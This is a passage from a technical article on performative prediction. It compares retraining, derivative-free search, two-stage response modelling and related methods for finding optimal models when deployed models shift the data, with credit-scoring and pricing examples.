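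When the data do jump, the direction of the jump can determine whether the performative risk is convex. In the earlier example where retraining alternates forever, the outcome drops from 1 to 0 when the forecast exceeds ½. The performative risk is (1 − θ)² up to ½ and θ² above it, which is convex even though ε is infinite. If the jump is instead self-fulfilling, so that the outcome is 0 for forecasts up to ½ and 1 with probability 0.9 for higher ones, the risk is not convex. A local search from θ = 0.6 then ends at θ = 0.9 with a risk of 0.09, although the risk is zero at θ = 0.

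### Direction instead of strength

The direction matters for smooth responses too. *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (Cyffers, Atif and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a pricing problem. Suppose a shop charges a price θ and faces demand z = 10 − 2θ, with a loss of −θz, the negative of its revenue. The performative risk is 2θ² − 10θ, which is convex and lowest at θ = 2.5. It would be convex for any downward-sloping demand line, however steep. If demand rose with θ instead, as in the promotion example, the same loss would make the risk concave, even if the slope were very slight. Retraining doesn't help the shop, because it treats demand as fixed and keeps raising the price.

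Cyffers and colleagues prove a similar result for classifiers. In lending terms, the classifier gives each applicant a score xᵀθ, and applicants who would default shift their features by Πθ, where Π is a fixed matrix. This adds θᵀΠθ to their scores. If Π is positive semidefinite, the added term is never negative and is convex in θ, so their scores are convex in θ too. The loss on these applicants is a convex, increasing function of their score, so it is also convex in θ. The performative risk is therefore convex, whatever the size of Π.

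The theorem covers the logistic loss, which is the standard choice for credit scoring and has too little curvature for the no-limit bound of Miller and colleagues. The condition on Π means that applicants' reactions make good and bad risks harder to tell apart, which fairly describes people gaming a credit score. But the theorem also assumes that the model doesn't change who repays, so it excludes loans that fail because the bank charged a high interest rate. Self-fulfilling effects of this kind broke convexity in the repayment example.

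An algorithm can also reach the global optimum without convexity. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) studies an agent that acts repeatedly in an environment whose rewards and dynamics depend on the agent's policy, as when a recommender system changes its users' habits. Earlier work had aimed only for stable policies. Chen and Huang prove that the objective is gradient dominant, meaning that a policy's shortfall from the best one is at most a constant times the improvement predicted from the local slope. If no direction has a predicted improvement, the policy is therefore globally optimal, even though the objective isn't convex. Their algorithm finds a near-optimal policy in polynomial time.

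The proof requires the environment to respond smoothly and the agent to visit every state often enough. It also adds to the reward a bonus for choosing actions at random, with a weight λ that must be large compared with the environment's response. If the environment's dynamics respond too strongly, no λ is large enough. If the condition fails only slightly, the guarantee allows an extra shortfall proportional to the size of the violation and the number of states. The guarantee is for the optimum of the reward plus the bonus, so raising λ makes the problem tractable partly by changing which policy counts as best, as with Hardt's penalty on large predictions.

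## Finding the optimum, and what the experiments show

When the performative risk is convex, a search can't get stuck in a false minimum. But a firm still can't simply follow the gradient downhill, because part of the gradient depends on how the data respond. Since PR(θ) = DPR(θ, θ), changing θ affects the risk in two ways, and the gradient is the sum of two parts:

- The fitting part is the slope as the scored model changes and the data stay fixed. A firm can calculate it from data it already has.
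- The response part is the slope as the data move and the scored model stays fixed. It depends on the distribution map, which the firm doesn't know.

Retraining and ordinary stochastic gradient descent use only the fitting part, so they settle at a stable model, where that part is zero.

Miller and colleagues show how retraining can fail, using data with mean εθ and variance 1 and the loss ½(z − θ)². With ε = 2, the performative risk is ½θ² + ½, which is lowest at θ = 0. At θ = 1 the data have mean 2, so the fitting part of the slope, which treats the data as fixed, is 1 − 2 = −1. Following that part alone would raise θ. But the mean of the data rises twice as fast as θ, so the response part is +2. The full slope is +1, so lowering θ reduces the risk. Retraining sets θ to the mean of the latest data, so θ goes from 1 to 2, 4 and 8, and the risk rises from 1 to 2.5, 8.5 and 32.5.

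### Searching by trial deployments

A derivative-free method estimates the whole slope from measured values of the performative risk. The version that Miller and colleagues tested moves the current model a small distance r in a random direction u, deploys the result and measures its risk. With d parameters, its estimate of the gradient is

(d/r)·PR(θ + ru)·u.

In the example above, let θ = 1 and r = 0.1. Half the time the firm deploys 1.1, measures a risk of 1.105 and estimates a slope of 11.05. The other half of the time it deploys 0.9, measures 0.905 and estimates −9.05. The estimates average to 1, the correct slope, but each is off by about 10 even if the firm measures the risk perfectly. Reducing r increases this noise, and raising it can bias the estimate. More parameters also make the search harder, because each trial explores only one direction.

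According to Miller and colleagues, such methods need about d²/Δ² samples, where Δ is the suboptimality gap the firm will accept. The methods assume little beyond convexity and work however the data respond to the model.

### The two-stage method

Miller and colleagues' own algorithm first learns how the data respond and then does the search on a computer. They work it out for location families, where deploying θ adds Mθ to every data point:

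1. Draw a random model θ_i, taking each parameter from a standard normal distribution. Deploy it and record one data point z_i. Do this n times.
2. Estimate M by least squares, choosing the matrix M̂ that minimizes the sum of ‖z_i − M̂θ_i‖². (If the baseline data don't average zero, also fit an intercept.)
3. Deploy the zero model and record n more data points. Since Mθ = 0 when θ = 0, these points show the data without performative effects.
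4. Simulate the data that any candidate θ would cause by adding M̂θ to each baseline point. Choose the θ with the lowest average loss on its own simulated data.

The last step requires no deployments, so a lender that later decides to penalize defaults can repeat it with a new loss, using the same M̂ and baseline data.

Theorem 4.1 of the paper bounds the suboptimality gap of the resulting model. If each data point has m coordinates and n is large enough, then with probability 1 − q the gap is at most of the order of

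(d + m + log(1/q))/n + 1/(qn).

When m is comparable to d, reaching a gap of Δ therefore takes about d/Δ samples. For d = 20 and Δ = 0.01, that is 2,000 samples, against 4,000,000 for derivative-free search, ignoring constants in both cases. High confidence requires many more samples, however. With q = 0.01, the last term is 100/n, which is more than the 40/n from d = m = 20.

The method converges quickly because small errors in M̂ add little risk. In the election example where the margin is 10 − 3θ, the best forecast is 2.5. If the forecaster estimates the response as −2.9 instead of −3, minimizing the simulated risk gives 2.564, and the excess risk is 0.033. Halving the estimation error cuts the excess risk to 0.008, about a quarter of what it was. The error in M̂ shrinks as 1/√n, so the excess risk shrinks as 1/n.

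This faster rate requires the data to follow a location family and the performative risk to be strongly convex, whereas derivative-free search only needs the risk to be convex. The constants also grow with the strength of the feedback. One term in the proof grows with the sixth power of the size of M, so the theorem guarantees very little when the feedback is strong.

### The experiments of 2021

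Miller and colleagues compared four algorithms on two simulated tasks, running each one 50 times. They tested the two-stage method, derivative-free search, and two versions of stochastic gradient descent that aim for a stable model. "Greedy" descent redeploys the model after every data point, while "lazy" descent collects more data before each successive deployment.

The first task was a linear regression with 20 parameters, like the election example. The outcome was bᵀx + Mθ plus noise, and the size of M, which equals ε, was either 0.01 or 100. Both versions of gradient descent came close to the lowest possible risk when ε was 0.01 but made no progress when it was 100. At 100, derivative-free search did better than gradient descent but was much slower than at 0.01, while the two-stage method worked about as well as it had at 0.01.

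The set-up explains the failure at ε = 100. Writing Σ for the covariance of the features and 0.01 for the variance of the noise, the performative risk is

PR(θ) = ½[(b − θ)ᵀΣ(b − θ) + (Mθ)² + 0.01].

The features average zero, so the shift Mθ is uncorrelated with them and has no effect on retraining. The stable model is b for any M, and the shift adds ½(Mb)² to its risk. This averages ε²/2 over the random draws of b and M, which is 0.00005 at ε = 0.01 and 5,000 at ε = 100. A model that predicts zero for everyone has an average risk of about 0.1 at most. At ε = 100, the vector of ones from which gradient descent started also has an average risk of about 5,000, so reaching the stable model would have brought no improvement.

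This large gap depends on the forecast having no intercept. With an intercept, the stable forecast would normally be optimal, as in the election example. The experiment shows how badly retraining can fail, but a forecaster could have avoided this failure by adding that one parameter.

The second task used the credit simulator from the 2020 paper. A bank fits a logistic regression with 11 parameters, and applicants shift some of their features in proportion to ε and the model's weights. With ε = 0.0001, the two-stage method and derivative-free search both reached clearly higher accuracy than gradient descent. The two-stage method needed a few thousand samples, while derivative-free search had not fully converged after a million.

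With ε = 100, the theory no longer guarantees convexity, but the two-stage method lost only a little accuracy. This is plausible because applicants can't game a model that gives no weight to the features they can change, and such models perform well in simulation when the estimate of M is accurate. Gradient descent stopped improving after about 10,000 samples. Derivative-free search never reached useful accuracy, despite extensive tuning.

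Miller and colleagues take the result at ε = 0.0001 as further evidence that stable models have much higher risk than optimal ones, even when feedback is weak. The suboptimality gap is at most (L_zε)²/(2γ), which makes this unlikely. They restrict the parameters to a radius of 10, so L_z is at most 10, and the regularizer of 0.002 gives γ = 0.002 (if it enters the loss with the usual factor of one half). The gap is then at most 0.001²/0.004 = 0.00025. For comparison, predicting 50% for everyone gives a logistic loss of about 0.69. Gaming can change an applicant's log-odds by at most 0.01, or a quarter of a percentage point in probability.

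More likely, gradient descent had not reached the stable model. Standard guarantees for stochastic gradient descent include a factor of 1/γ², which is 250,000 here. The two-stage method also had a computational advantage, since it optimized on its stored data until further steps gained almost nothing. Miller and colleagues tried several settings for derivative-free search and kept the best, but for gradient descent they used step sizes suggested in earlier work. Running all four algorithms with ε = 0 would settle the question, because the stable and optimal models would then be the same and any remaining difference would have to come from the algorithms.

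The bound applies to risk, but the figure shows accuracy according to its caption and risk according to the appendix. Accuracy depends only on which side of a cutoff each applicant falls on, so two models with nearly equal risk can differ in accuracy if many applicants are close to the cutoff.

### When the response model is wrong

In both experiments the data followed a location family, as the two-stage method assumes. Real applicants may not respond so simply. Lin and Zrnic (2024), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, studied what happens when the assumed response is wrong. They allow any family of distribution maps with a few unknown parameters. The firm fits the parameters to data from trial deployments and deploys the model that would be optimal if the fitted map were true. Two errors matter:

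- The misspecification error is the largest difference, over all models, between the true performative risk and the risk implied by the best map in the family.
- The statistical error is the largest difference between the risk implied by that best map and the risk implied by the map fitted to limited data.

Lin and Zrnic proved that the suboptimality gap is at most twice the sum of the misspecification error and the statistical error. The factor of two arises because a simulated risk that is off by at most E can make the chosen model look up to E better than it is and the true optimum look up to E worse. For many problems the statistical error falls roughly as 1/√n, but the misspecification error remains however much data the firm collects.

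They illustrate this with a biased coin. Suppose the chance of success is 0.5 + 0.2θ + 0.1θ², where θ is the forecast, between 0 and 1. A forecaster who leaves out the squared term and fits 0.5 + cθ to data from uniformly random forecasts will find c = 0.275. Under squared loss, the results are:

| Model | Forecast | Actual chance of success | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 1.000 | 0.800 | 0.200 |
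| From the fitted line | 0.806 | 0.726 | 0.205 |
| Stable | 0.683 | 0.683 | 0.216 |

The forecast from the fitted line is well short of the optimum, but it removes about two thirds of the stable model's excess risk. The misspecification error here is 0.025, so the theorem's bound on the excess risk is 0.05, ten times the actual excess.

Lin and Zrnic also ran two simulations. In one, the data depended on θ through a linear term and a quadratic term, but the fitted map included only the linear term. In the other, people changed their features to game a classifier, and their penalty grew with the size of the change raised to the power 2, 2.5 or 3. The fitted map always used 2. The excess risk quickly approached zero when the map's form was correct, and otherwise settled just as quickly at a positive value. Derivative-free search improved slowly throughout, and greedy gradient descent converged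 to a suboptimal model.

A response model can also miss the feedback completely. Suppose half of a population has an outcome of 10 + θ and the other half 10 − θ. The average outcome is always 10, so a linear fit shows no response, and the two-stage method forecasts 10. This is the stable forecast, as in the earlier example where the forecast affects only volatility, and at ε = 1 it has twice the lowest possible risk.

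*Trust-Region Optimization for Performative Prediction without Response Modeling* (Du, Xie and Dong, 2026) tested a similar case on credit and income data. When everyone responded in the same linear way, the two-stage method did better than the paper's own method, which assumes no response model. When two groups responded in opposite directions, the two-stage method ended with a larger gradient of the performative risk than it started with.

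A firm can guard against the worst of these failures by deploying the model selected through simulation, measuring its actual risk, and going back to the stable model if that risk is higher than the stable model's. This doesn't show how far either model is from the optimum, but it limits how long the firm would use a bad one.

### Between pure search and a full response model

Du and colleagues' method calculates the fitting part of the gradient from current data and uses trial deployments only for the response part. At each step it deploys d slightly altered models, one for each parameter, and measures how the current model's loss changes on the data they cause. It then deploys the model with the lowest predicted risk within a limited distance of the current one. If the risk falls by about as much as predicted, the method keeps the new model and usually allows a longer step next time. Otherwise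 it returns to the old model and tries a shorter step.

With the same total number of samples, this method did best of the six tested whenever the groups responded differently. Its guarantee is weaker than the two-stage method's because it only finds a point where the gradient is small, which may not be the optimum if the risk isn't convex. To reach a gradient of size a, it needs about 1/a² steps, with up to d³/a⁴ samples per step. Du and colleagues found that fewer samples were enough in practice.

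Performative gradient descent, which Izzo, Ying and Zou proposed in 2021, estimates the response part by assuming a form for the data distribution. For example, it can assume a mixture of normal distributions whose means depend on θ, then estimate from successive deployments how those means move. This dependence can take any smooth form, so the method is more flexible than one that assumes a location family. But Lin and Zrnic could not use it in their gaming simulation because it needs a formula for the probability density, which the data did not have.

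Bandit methods also don't need convexity. They treat each model as an option whose risk the firm learns by trying it. Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022) improved on the standard approach by using data from each deployment to assess models the firm has not deployed. As with the bound on the shift gain, PR(θ) is within L_zεr of DPR(φ, θ) if φ and θ are a distance r apart. A firm that has deployed φ can calculate DPR(φ, θ), and it can rule θ out if DPR(φ, θ) − L_zεr is above the best risk it has measured.

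The method requires a known bound on ε and converges very slowly when there are many parameters. According to Lin and Zrnic, its excess risk falls as n^(−1/(d+1)). With 20 parameters, reaching an excess risk of 0.01 would take about 10⁴² samples, ignoring constants. This is a strong reason to use a response model, even one that is somewhat wrong.

### Trying models on real people

All of these methods learn by deploying models that the firm doesn't expect to keep. In the two-stage method, each of the first n applicants faces a model with random weights, so missed payments would raise an applicant's credit score about half the time. The method then deploys the zero model, which gives everyone the same score. The d/Δ rate measures only the quality of the final model, not the losses during the search. Bandit methods count these losses as regret. Du and colleagues acknowledge that trial deployments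 may affect people even when their algorithm rejects the step.

Trials also take time. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that real-world experiments are rare in this field partly because people may take years to change their finances before they apply for another loan. The two-stage method assumes that each data point reflects the full response to its model, but an applicant can hardly adapt to a model that the bank uses for one decision. In the credit simulator, derivative-free search collected 100 samples per trial model, so its million samples required 10,000 models, which would take 200 years at 50 releases a year.

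The two-stage method can work with far fewer deployments if its assumptions hold. To estimate M, a firm needs to deploy only a baseline and d suitably varied models, each to many people. For the credit simulator, that is 12 deployments. This compares well with the roughly d·log(1/a) deployments that Farina and Perdomo need for a stable mixture, though their method makes no assumption about the response. With exactly d + 1 deployments, a linear response always fits the average data perfectly, so the firm would need more deployments to test whether the response is linear.

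The trial models needn't be completely random either. Miller and colleagues mention that other distributions would work if they vary every parameter. A bank could therefore make small changes to its current model, and use the current model's data as the baseline after subtracting the estimated shift. But changes a tenth as large require about 100 times as many samples for the same accuracy in M̂. The bank would also learn less about how people would respond to a very different model, which matters most when the optimum is far from the current model.

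There is some field evidence that anticipating people's responses improves decision rules. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, estimated how costly it is for people to manipulate different behaviors and built those costs into their decision rules. In a large preregistered experiment in Kenya, these rules outperformed rules from standard supervised learning. The result supports the idea behind the two-stage method, but it doesn't measure the suboptimality gap because the experiment didn't include a comparison with a model retrained until it was stable.
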